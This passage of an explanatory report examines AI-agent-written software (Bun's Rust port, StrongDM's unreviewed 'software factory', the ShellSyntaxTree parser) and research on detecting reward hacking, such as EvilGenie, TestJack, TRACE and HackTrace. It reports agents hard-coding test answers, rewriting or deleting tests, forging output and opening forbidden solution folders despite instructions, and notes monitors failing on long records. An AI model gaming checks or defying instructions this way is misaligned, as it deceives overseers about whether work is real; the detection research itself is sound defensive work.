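*Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) reports that on May 17, Sumner added Miri checks for selected parts of Bun and fixed another serious memory fault. By July, Miri was running automatically on a growing share of the code. According to Rust's documentation, a clean result covers only the runs that Miri observed. A failure, however, proves that the code is unsound. The port had passed more than a million checks by then, but they weren't designed to detect the kind of fault that Miri found.

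### Release and use

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on June 17, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. This is good evidence that the port works for a demanding product, although Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, found that the Rust version handled failures that the old version had not. It also warned that the unsafe code needed auditing and the translated code still needed review.

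The stable release took longer. On July 27, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that there still wasn't one, and that the $165,000 left out the cost of running the tests and of all the work since the merge. Open pull requests from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, according to Piirainen in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most of the project's pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude". These numbers don't measure code quality, but they suggest that agents were proposing changes much faster than the team could handle them.

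*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust version on August 20, fourteen weeks after the merge. It reported more than 2,900 fixed issues. By October 10, the team had reached version 1.4.3, which fixed another 166.

### Kelley's criticism

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published the best-known criticism, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), the day after Sumner's post. He argues that relying on the test suite is contradictory, because a suite that could not catch the bugs in the Zig code should not be trusted to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

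Kelley is right that the suite was insufficient, as the 19 regressions confirm. But the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the suite's main job during the port was to detect differences from the old version, which is easier than detecting every bug. The Rust compiler was supposed to deal with many of the memory bugs the suite had missed. That leaves faults neither covers, such as mistakes in unsafe code and lines that mean something different in Rust. Sumner never claimed the suite would catch everything, and wrote that a change of this size could not avoid regressions. Calling the code "unreviewed" is also too strong, unless only human review counts.

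Kelley also argues that Bun's real problem was too little time spent finding and fixing bugs, which a new language doesn't solve. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replies that the Rust compiler catches many mistakes that Zig programmers find later, through tests and special tools. It concedes that the team could have restructured the Zig code instead, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper. Sumner offers one piece of evidence for Rust. After building the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. The team had tried to fix the memory leak in Zig but wasn't confident enough in the fix to merge it.

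Kelley has a good point about the smaller size of the new program. Sumner lists it among the benefits of the rewrite, but his own figures attribute only 6.8 of the 18 megabytes saved on Linux to the initial port. Their accounts of earlier testing also differ. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock, while Kelley says the team had told Zig's developers in calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be true if the fuzzing began after those calls.

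Kelley isn't a neutral critic. Bun had given Zig's foundation $60,000 a year before the relationship broke down, and much of the post is a personal attack on Sumner. These are reasons to check Kelley's factual claims, but the argument about the tests doesn't depend on them.

### Why a port is easier to oversee

Someone who asks for a new program usually doesn't specify what it should do in every situation, so the agent fills the gaps. In a port, the old program already settles most of what the new one should do. If the Zig version ignores an odd byte, the Rust version should ignore it too. The old program is therefore an oracle, like GCC in the work on Claude's C Compiler.

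It also makes the tests more trustworthy. The existing program has already passed them, so a new failure usually means that the translation is wrong, or at least behaves differently. The agents also kept the structure of the Zig code, so each Rust file had an original to compare it with. A stored table of answers would have stood out next to a Zig file without one.

A port doesn't need an existing test suite. Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs team, used agents to port a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran both versions through seven realistic tasks and compared the results, and a final check compared the output of every command. Seven tasks are few for a program of that size, so Claude also designed a broader set of tests and ran it for four nights, fixing what failed.

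Because of these advantages, Bun's success is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on new software. Gergely adds in *The Pulse* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite, and Bun had both. Comparison with an old program also has limits, since it covers only the inputs someone tries, and agents can copy the original's bugs, as they did with the file names.

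The old program also becomes a less useful reference as the new one grows. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) announced a tool for checking TypeScript code that is also a port and passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. But the same release added features the Zig version never had, such as `Bun.FetchSession`. For those, the team has to decide what correct behaviour is and write the tests itself.

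## StrongDM and ShellSyntaxTree: projects that do without human code review

Sumner read some of Bun's new code and could compare it with the old program. A team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's computer systems, decided to write new software without reading any of its code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the team works. The programmer Aaron Stannard also doesn't read most of the code in ShellSyntaxTree, a smaller security-related program, but he thinks few projects are suitable for this.

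### StrongDM's software factory

McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. Its rules forbid people to write or review code. Instead, they describe what the software should do and design the checks, and agents write and revise the code until it passes. McCarthy calls this a software factory, and also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models could still improve. Willison (2026) points out in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that $1,000 a day comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer.

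The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents started taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that consists of `return true`, much like the earlier password check that always returned "valid". Agents could also rewrite tests that were stored with the code.

The team therefore began writing scenarios, each of which describes a user's task from start to finish. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get a manager's approval and then open it. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where agents can't edit them or write special cases for them. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

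These scenarios may be less independent than SpecBench's held-out tests, which only scored finished work. According to StrongDM's *Core Philosophy*, agents keep revising the software until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing. The agents learn something from each failure, so over many attempts they may fit the code to scenarios they have never read. The size of this problem depends on how much they learn about each failure, which McCarthy doesn't explain. The team could avoid it by saving some scenarios for a single check at the end.

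Much of StrongDM's software itself uses AI and may behave differently on each run, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence of how well it works. The team therefore measures what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model helps judge which runs would do so.

If 190 out of 200 runs were satisfactory, the score would be 95%. That might be acceptable if employees had to ask for access twice in the other ten runs, but not if former employees could still open the spreadsheet. Both kinds of failure lower the score equally, so it is a poor basis for releasing security software unless the team also sets a stricter limit for dangerous failures.

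### Simulated copies of outside services

The software Willison saw managed people's permissions across several services, so the scenarios needed those services too. Running thousands of scenarios an hour on the real ones would exceed their usage limits and could look like an attack, so StrongDM's agents built working copies of Okta (logins), Jira (task tracking), Slack (workplace chat) and three Google products. McCarthy calls the collection the Digital Twin Universe. The team can also use it to test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

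As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the public documentation for a service's API (the commands other programs use to communicate with the service) and had the agent write an imitation of the service. Simulated employees then used these imitations. One screenshot shows several of these employees introducing themselves in the imitation Slack.

If the agent misunderstood Slack's documentation, StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still fail with the real Slack. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, reduced this risk by testing them with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to the real services. Taylor wanted every library to work with the copy exactly as it does with the original. The check is useful because the libraries existed before the copies, but it covers only the features the libraries use.

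The real service can also change after the copy is built. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by a member of the StrongDM team, lists this among the ways a factory can fail. Periodically sending the same requests to both would reveal many of the differences.

### A parser that its developer rarely reads

Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser for Bash and PowerShell, two languages in which people type commands to a computer. Netclaw, an AI assistant that Stannard also develops, uses it to decide when to ask for permission. According to Netclaw's *Security Architecture*, a user who approves `git push` also approves longer commands that start with those words. Netclaw is supposed to split a compound command and check each part separately. Here is one with two parts:

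```bash
git pull && rm -r reports
```

The first part downloads the latest version of a project, and the second deletes a folder called "reports". If the parser missed the `&&` and treated the whole line as one `git pull` command, anyone who had approved `git pull` would also have approved the deletion.

When Stannard wrote about the project, Codex had been working on it unattended for about two and a half days. Stannard considers this reasonable because the parser has a narrow job, is easy to check, and gives quick feedback when it goes wrong.

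The job is narrow because the parser reports only how a command is structured, not whether it is safe. If a command depends on something the parser can't determine, such as a value set elsewhere, the parser reports that it can't analyse the command. The example code in NuGet's *ShellSyntaxTree 0.1.5* recommends refusing such commands or asking the user. An agent working on the parser therefore has less reason to make it return a guess. This doesn't help when the parser analyses a command incorrectly without reporting a problem.

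To make checking easy, Stannard collected thousands of commands that AI models had issued through Netclaw, removed private details, and used them to test the parser. The PowerShell commands are synthetic but cover the same uses. The parser can process thousands of commands in under a minute, so it is retested on the whole collection after every change.

Stannard calls this verification rather than testing because it tries to be exhaustive. But Stannard also accepts that no collection can include every possible command, so it is really a large test suite. In the May 2026 version described on NuGet, the repository included 115 test commands alongside the code. Agents working there could presumably read them, which makes them visible tests, unlike StrongDM's scenarios. The expected results may also contain mistakes, since Stannard admits not knowing either language well enough to model it fully.

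Feedback is quick because Stannard controls Netclaw, the program that uses the parser. Stannard tries new versions there, looks for commands the parser handled wrongly and adds them to the collection. A day or two of work is enough to find new patterns. Real use acts as the held-out test, as with Bun.

This feedback is probably better at finding harmless mistakes than dangerous ones. Users see Netclaw's unnecessary permission requests and may be annoyed enough to report them. But a command that Netclaw wrongly approves just runs, so someone has to search the records to find the mistake. Stannard looks for both kinds.

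Netclaw also blocks some destructive commands and any access to stored credentials, whatever the user has approved. However, it doesn't isolate commands from the rest of the computer at the operating-system level. The parser's NuGet page also promotes it for rules that block access to sensitive folders. If Netclaw uses it for those rules too, a single parsing mistake could let a command past more than one defence.

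### Why a billing system would not qualify

Stannard says that people should read most AI-written code, and that most projects don't meet the three conditions. Applications for end users are especially unsuitable because they handle private data and connect to many other systems, which makes them hard to check.

Suppose a company asks an agent for a billing system that "charges customers fairly when they change plans". A customer moves from a $30 plan to a $60 plan halfway through the month. The system could charge $15 more for the rest of the month, $30 more, or nothing until the next bill. Someone at the company has to choose. If the agent chooses and also writes the tests, the tests will pass even if the company wanted something else.

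The job is also broad, since billing includes tax, refunds and failed payments. Feedback is slow because customers may not notice a mistake until the next bill, and those who paid too little may never mention it. By the time someone reports the mistake, the company may have charged thousands of people the wrong amount.

Parts of the system could still qualify. Once the company has written down an exact rule for changing plans, a function that applies the rule has a narrow task, and a team can check the function on thousands of invented customers in seconds. If the company is replacing an older system it trusts, it can also compare the new bills with last year's. The conditions are therefore more useful for deciding which parts of a project to read than for approving or rejecting the whole project.

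StrongDM's software resembles the billing system more than the parser, because it has to work with so many services. The simulated copies make checking cheaper and faster but don't make the job narrower. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* is closer to Stannard's position than McCarthy's rules are. It recommends starting with one tedious, well-defined job, such as fixing a particular kind of bug, and having a person check risky changes. Agents submit pull requests with evidence, including a run that shows the bug before the change and one that shows it gone afterwards.

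The guide also requires that agents be able to report that no change is needed. Otherwise, an agent that can't find the bug may invent one and fix that. It may also forge test output, so the guide keeps the checks out of the agent's reach.

### The public record

There appears to be no public record of defects or incidents in the software from StrongDM's factory. McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or defect counts, and Willison reports working demonstrations but no error rates. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment* complained about the lack of numbers. Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The sale shows that a buyer valued the business, but not whether the unread code is good.

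Stannard acknowledges that new versions of ShellSyntaxTree sometimes break things that used to work, but doesn't say how often or how seriously. Thousands of Netclaw installations depend on the parser, so it has had more use than a demonstration would. But without a count of wrongly approved commands, nobody outside the project can tell how safe the parser is.

### The case for leaving code unread

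The main argument for doing without code review is that people's time is better spent deciding what the software should do and how to check it. CXDB, a program StrongDM has published that stores the histories of agents' conversations, has about 32,200 lines. Reading it once at 400 lines an hour would take about 80 hours, or 31 weeks for someone who reviews code as much as the median Google developer. If agents then rewrote a large part of it, much of that reading would be wasted, but a good scenario would still work for checking the new version.

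Ordinary review may also be less valuable than programmers assume. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), AI agents turned one open-source team's past review comments into 57 checks and applied them to about 500 recent pull requests. More than half of the pull requests failed at least one check, and both people and review bots had missed 71% of the problems found. Later fixes touched the same lines in only 20 of the 345 missed cases that Claude could trace, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code.

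The misses therefore caused little visible harm, but the follow-up lasted at most six weeks and counted only bugs that somebody had fixed. Reviewers also raised 75% of the problems that needed judgement, such as those involving several processes running at once, and people alone raised 43%. The 75% figure is probably too high because the checks came from the reviewers' own comments. These results are a good reason to automate routine checks, but a much weaker reason to stop reading code altogether.

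### The case against

A scenario tests only what somebody thought to include. SpecBench's agents passed nearly all their visible tests but failed many held-out ones, and software tested with scenarios could likewise fail users whose needs no scenario covers. Attackers are a particular problem for security software. Testers can try well-known attacks on any program, such as typing database commands into a form, and StrongDM lists "adversarial use" among its sources of feedback. Another Hacker News commenter went too far in arguing that testers won't try that attack unless they understand the code well enough to suspect a weakness. But someone reading the code might notice an unusual weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

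Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges whether it works. If both models misunderstand how permissions should pass from a manager to an assistant, the judge may approve a run that gives the assistant too much access. More scenarios won't help if the judge makes the same mistake in each one. People can prevent some of these errors by writing precise expected results. The next section covers how accurate model judges are.

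The greatest worry in the article is that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary bugs, because agents can investigate them too. Codex repaired 11 faults in Claude's C Compiler although Regehr did not read the repairs closely. The worry is more convincing for failures that agents can't fix, such as when new features kept breaking old ones in that compiler. If that happened at StrongDM, someone would have to start reading tens of thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, possibly while customers were locked out of their systems or intruders were inside them.

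It is also unclear who would be responsible for the damage. Stanford Law School notes that the engineers, the AI provider and the company selling the product could each be blamed, and that contracts still use disclaimers from when people wrote and reviewed the code. A company could tell customers that its software had passed a satisfaction threshold, but no industry standard sets that threshold.

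## EvilGenie, TRACE and HackTrace: which methods detect special-cased tests

StrongDM's team relies on hidden scenarios and a language model to judge its software, but it has published no figures on how well either detects shortcuts. Several research groups have measured detection on smaller tasks, where they could check which programs contained reward hacking. Their detectors run the program on new inputs, read its code, record which files the agent opened or changed, or examine the calculations inside the AI model as it writes.

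### Held-out tests, file checks and AI judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three detection methods on the same programs. The researchers gave agents 154 difficult problems from programming contests, with ten minutes for each. For each problem, the agent could read and change a folder containing the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten.

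EvilGenie's first method flagged any program that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, much like SpecBench's reward hacking gap. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third was an LLM judge, a language model that read the problem and the finished code and decided whether the code took a shortcut. People then reviewed every flagged program.

The paper's detailed tables give these results for 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, of which 11 were hacks (the text says 12):

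| Method | Programs flagged | Hacks among them | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Check for changed test files | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5) | 12 | 9 | 2 |

The judge did best, although 11 hacks are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers checked only a sample of the programs that no method had flagged, so all three methods may have missed some hacks.

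Three of the five hacks that the held-out tests missed had also failed some visible tests, so the rule didn't flag them. In some cases, Claude had hard-coded answers to only a few of the tests. The other two hacks passed every test. Of the six flagged programs that weren't hacks, three were honest attempts that were too slow or didn't handle an unusual case. The other three used rough rules that work for many but not all inputs, which Gabor and colleagues count as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking.

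The file check found nothing because neither agent had changed its tests. Google's Gemini CLI, which isn't in the table, deleted the test script at least five times, but only after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. A file check takes little effort and is worth having, but it can't detect special-casing, which leaves the test files unchanged.

Seven of the 11 hacks came from only nine problems with flawed tests. Some of these tests contradicted the problem, and others accepted only one of several right answers. A legitimate solution could hardly pass them, so a cluster of hacks may mean the tests need fixing. Both of the judge's misses involved a problem with a wrong test. The judge couldn't see the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake.

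### Special cases around a real calculation

A hack can pass held-out tests if most of its code is genuine. Suppose a car park charges $3 for each hour or part of an hour, up to $20 a day. The visible tests are 60 minutes ($3), 150 minutes ($9) and 600 minutes ($20). An agent might write this:

```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
    if minutes == 150:
        return 9
    if minutes == 600:
        return 20
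    return 3 * (minutes // 60)
```

The last line is a real calculation, but it ignores part-hours and the daily limit. The two special cases let the function pass the visible tests despite these mistakes. If the held-out tests happen to use 120 and 300 minutes, the function returns the right fees, $6 and $15, and passes those too. Similarly, in EvilGenie, three of Claude's rough solutions passed every test because the tests didn't cover the inputs on which those solutions fail.

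*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 150 programs that special-cased the visible tests and also passed the hidden ones. Nearly all of them added unneeded ready-made answers to code that could already solve the hidden cases. Comparing test scores wouldn't reveal these special cases, but someone reading the code could find them easily.

Changing the inputs slightly can expose special cases that hide a mistake. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, built an automated system that does this. TestJack collects the fixed values in a program and looks for the same values in the tests. Many matches are innocent. In the car park example, 150, 600, 9 and 20 all appear in the tests, but an honest function would also contain the 20, because it is the daily limit. So the next step is to change the suspicious inputs a little:

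| Minutes | Correct fee | Fee from the function |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | $9 | $9 |
| 151 | $9 | $6 |
| 600 | $20 | $20 |
| 601 | $20 | $30 |

One extra minute makes the first stay $3 cheaper. A tester would know this was wrong without working out the correct fee, because a longer stay should never cost less. The tester has to know about the daily limit to spot the mistake at 601 minutes. The correct fee itself rises from $9 to $12 between 180 and 181 minutes, so a sudden change alone isn't suspicious. The check therefore needs either the right answer or a rule that every right answer follows.

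### Writing tests after seeing the program

TestJack also writes new tests for each submission. Yao and colleagues used it to audit 4,487 submissions that had already passed one of five coding benchmarks. An agent running on GPT-5.5 lists the task's requirements, examines the submission and writes tests for any requirement the submission may violate. A new test counts against the submission only if a known correct solution passes it. Another agent rejects tests that check for anything the task doesn't require.

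TestJack found a violation in 1,545 submissions, or 34.4%. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug fixes, to 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests specifically to avoid such weaknesses. (It was higher still on a fifth benchmark, but that figure comes from only 28 submissions.)

These are not rates of reward hacking, because many of the programs may have just overlooked a requirement. In one clearer case, involving the website Open Library, the program had to count the reader's notes that it couldn't move because of a conflict. The benchmark's test contained one conflict, and the submitted code always reported one. TestJack exposed this by testing several conflicts at once. Even here, Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent, because the task description itself included the phrase "one failure".

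Tests written in advance were much less effective. On three of the benchmarks, a rival system that strengthens the tests before seeing any submissions caught 9.9% of the programs that TestJack's full audit had rejected. A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few submissions for each task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. It caught 72.4% of the same programs for about 15% of the cost. However, the full audit had accepted about half of the programs that the cheaper version rejected, partly because some task descriptions were ambiguous.

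Most new software has no known correct solution to check the new tests against. A team porting an existing program could use the old version, as Bun's developers did. StrongDM's team would have to decide for each new test whether the expected answer was right.

### Judging several pieces of work together

EvilGenie's judge read only the finished code, but a judge can also read the trajectory, which is the record of an agent's messages, commands, edits and test runs. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on TRACE, a set of 517 trajectories. Of these, 268 contain at least one of 54 categories of hack, from weakened tests to abuse of the agent's tools, and 249 contain none. Claude Code generated the trajectories, and three software engineers rejected about a fifth of them. The set therefore consists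 of plausible imitations of real work, with hacks designed to be hard to spot.

GPT-5.2 had the best score of the six models tested in January 2026. It scored 45% when it judged one trajectory at a time and 63% when it saw several together. These percentages are averages of F1 scores, which penalise both missed hacks and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of hacked and honest work, so 45% is poor and 63% is only moderate.

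Comparison probably helps because the other trajectories show the judge what ordinary work looks like. A long time limit, for example, could be a sensible precaution or a way to avoid fixing slow code, and the judge can tell which more easily if it sees how other agents set theirs. Consistent with this, judges were better at naming the type of hack when most of the group was honest. Most of that improvement came from seeing five trajectories instead of one, and ten added little.

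A team could apply this by having several agents do the same task and showing a judge all the results. This would multiply the cost and might not help if most of the agents took the same shortcut.

The judges often wrongly excused a hack because the user in the trajectory had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. Openness is a fair reason to judge an agent less harshly, but a user's acceptance means little if the user hasn't read the code. The judges also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering.

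A judge may even notice a shortcut without recognising it as one. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, set up a record-keeping task in which an agent could raise its score without doing the work. In 60 runs by a small Llama model, there were 14 attempts to do so by known methods and 35 honest failures. The judges and a simple program with two fixed rules produced these results:

| Detector | Attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
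|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model, first set of instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Small Llama model, second set of instructions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's instructions mostly traded missed hacks for false alarms. The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them for exactly these shortcuts. Kezendirane then scripted 30 runs with an unfamiliar shortcut, in which the agent raised its score by doing extra work nobody had asked for. Gemini usually described the extra work accurately but flagged none of the runs, even when instructed to flag anything that raised the score without real progress. A sensible arrangement would use fixed rules for known shortcuts and the judge for everything else, without assuming that the judge will recognise new ones.

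Adding a second model judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *BAITBENCH*, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human verdict in only 19 of 25 cases (76%). The researchers chose those cases partly to examine disagreements, so the judges' usual accuracy is probably higher. Still, two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

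In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HackBench to test whether AI research agents can identify exactly where a hack occurred, and found that current agents still don't do this well enough. Locating a hack is harder than answering TRACE's yes-or-no question, but it is useful because a reviewer who knows where to look has much less to read.

### Reading the model's internal calculations

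A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each word or fragment of code it writes. HackTrace, the detector built by Jiang and colleagues, looks for patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany shortcuts. It combines these patterns with simple features of the finished files, such as how many of the visible tests' answers appear in the code, and it doesn't need to run the program.

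To train and test it, the researchers collected 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on contest problems. They encouraged the model to take shortcuts, which it did in about a fifth of them. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels, and a human annotator agreed with 97% of a sample of 305. A trajectory counted as a shortcut whether or not the attempt worked. This matters because detectors trained only on successful hacks were poor at recognising failed ones when the agent could edit its tests. If an agent tries to delete a failing test and still doesn't pass, a reviewer has good reason to check its other work.

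HackTrace caught 99% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest attempts. Its AUC was 0.997, which means that when given one shortcut and one honest attempt at the same problem, it scored the shortcut higher 99.7% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Most users of commercial agents can't see a model's internal calculations, but they may not need them to detect shortcuts. A detector that used only features of the files caught 75% of the shortcuts at the same 1% false-alarm rate. When the agent couldn't edit its tests, seven features of the program's text gave an AUC of 0.978. Jiang and colleagues concluded that most hard-coded answers in their experiment could be detected from the text alone.

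These results may be too optimistic for ordinary use, because the instructions invited blatant shortcuts. With neutral instructions and tests that the agent couldn't edit, only 37 of 4,000 trajectories contained a shortcut. Six detectors, including parts of HackTrace but not the combined version, caught 70% to 87% of these and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest work. One of HackTrace's main components was also less accurate on an unfamiliar set of programming problems, with an AUC of only 0.634. Any detector may also become less reliable if agents learn to evade it.

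### Planting shortcuts to be certain of catching them

Human and AI judges can both be wrong about whether an agent cheated. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, the experiment described earlier, Roth and colleagues avoided relying on judgement by logging every time an agent opened a folder of planted solutions or tests. A note in the folder explained that the files were for checking the tasks. Every recorded access really happened, but the method detects no other kind of cheating. An agent could special-case the tests of its own program without opening the folder, so the measured rates are a lower limit on reward hacking.

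This precision makes it possible to measure whether instructions help. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about leaked information to 5.7%. When told not to open files containing solutions or tests, it never did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and it still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when forbidden to read the folder.

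Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic test, because people usually don't know which shortcut an agent will find. A team could also plant a decoy file of answers in its own project. If an agent opened the file, its work would deserve closer inspection, though an agent that didn't open it could still be cheating in another way.

Opening a file isn't always deceptive, either. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The automatic record counts this the same as secretly copying the answer, so someone has to read the trajectory to tell the two apart.

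### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing finds faults that a set of tests would miss. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and reruns the tests. The planted fault is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

Suppose the car park also lets people stay free for up to ten minutes. An honest function could look like this:

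```python
import math

def parking_fee(minutes):
    if minutes <= 10:
        return 0
    hours = math.ceil(minutes / 60)
    return min(3 * hours, 20)
```

Here `ceil` rounds up to a whole hour, and `min` applies the daily limit by choosing the smaller number. The three visible tests would catch some planted faults but not others:

| Planted change | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round down instead of up | 150 minutes costs $6 instead of $9 | Caught |
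| Choose the larger number instead of the smaller | 60 minutes costs $20 instead of $3 | Caught |
| Change `<= 10` to `< 10` | Exactly 10 minutes costs $3 instead of nothing | Survives |
| Change `<= 10` to `< 11` | None, if stays are in whole minutes | Survives |

The third change shows that no test checks a ten-minute stay, so an agent could leave out the free period and still pass. The last change is harmless because the program behaves as before. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls such cases "equivalent mutants" and warns that they can make the results ambiguous. Somebody has to work out which surviving faults matter.

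The paper recommends the technique especially when a single agent writes both the program and its tests. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a follow-up step in which an agent writes a new test for each surviving fault. The test must pass on the original program and fail on the altered one.

Evidence on the quality of agents' tests is mixed. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared tests in five collections of Python code, partly by planting several thousand faults in the code, and found Claude's tests about as good as people's. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote whole test suites from specifications. They often tested the main functions but left out unusual cases and combinations of inputs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program with one input file and missed a fault that appeared only with two. Both findings could be true,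 since people also leave out unusual cases.

Mutation testing shows where an agent could cut corners without failing a test, which helps a reviewer decide what to read, but it doesn't detect reward hacking directly. It also doesn't check whether the expected answers are right. If an agent wrongly assumes the car park rounds down and writes its tests to match, those tests will catch planted faults while confirming the wrong fee. Mutation testing is also slow. Running a ten-minute test suite for each of 1,000 planted faults takes about a week on one machine.

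### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 2% contain reward hacking. A detector catches 80% of the hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the honest changes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

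Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are true. The detector flags a small share of honest changes, but honest changes outnumber hacks 49 to 1. If half of the changes contained hacks, as in TRACE, the same detector would raise 400 true alarms and 25 false ones. An evenly mixed benchmark can therefore make a detector's alarms look much more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

The assumed rates are realistic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four LLM judges on coding tasks. They caught between 67% and 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 11.1% of the honest work. Gabor and colleagues cite similar figures from METR. Here is what some of the detectors would do with 1,000 changes if 2% were hacked:

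| Detector | Hacks caught | Honest work flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | 84% | 11.1% | 17 | 109 |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% | 17 | 46 |
| METR's detector | 83% | 4.6% | 17 | 45 |
| GPT-5 as judge in EvilGenie | 82% | 1.0% | 16 | 10 |
| HackTrace, combined version | 99% | 1.0% | 20 | 10 |

The detectors faced different tasks, so the table isn't a fair ranking. But the first four catch nearly the same number of hacks, while their false alarms range from 10 to 109. For a team with little time to review, reducing false alarms can help more than catching one or two extra hacks.

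A detector with many false alarms can still save reviewers a lot of reading. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request had 61 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading 65 flagged changes of that size would take about 10 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take more than 150. Only four of the unread changes, or 0.4%, would contain hacks. The savings depend on reviewers continuing to read carefully even though three out of four alarms are false.

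Another option is to add a second check. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a system in which rules that take little compute select suspicious trajectories and an LLM judge then reviews them. The judge is told that most of the selected cases are false alarms and that its job is to remove them. If a second detector had the same accuracy as the one in the example and made unrelated mistakes, about 13 true alarms and two false ones would remain, but the system would miss seven of the 20 hacks instead of four. In practice, the second detector would probably remove fewer false alarms than this, because both detectors are likely to flag unusual but legitimate code.

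### From small tasks to whole projects

Most of these experiments used small programs. EvilGenie's agents each wrote one file in ten minutes. Qwen3-8B had at most three attempts per problem, each no longer than a page or two of code. Yao and colleagues left out projects such as C compilers because building and testing them repeatedly would have taken too long. Gabor and colleagues expect shortcuts to be harder to detect in larger codebases. They cite ImpossibleBench, where judges did substantially worse on changes to real projects than on contest problems.

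Long records can also make detection harder. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity. That study wasn't about special-cased tests, but agents can easily produce that much text while building a large program. Dividing the record into short pieces would help only if a single piece contained enough evidence of the shortcut.

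Checking each file separately would also produce many false alarms. Bun's agents translated 1,448 files. Even if none contained a hack, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of hack-free files would raise about 72 false alarms. Nobody has measured what share of files in such a project contain hacks, so there is no good way to predict how many alarms would be correct.

Some failures aren't visible in any one file. The features of SpecBench's SQL database failed only when they were used together, and the project contained no stored answers or altered tests for a detector to find. The check that changes the input might have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to combine the features.

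## OpenAI's automated code reviewer, and when a weaker reviewer can check a stronger agent

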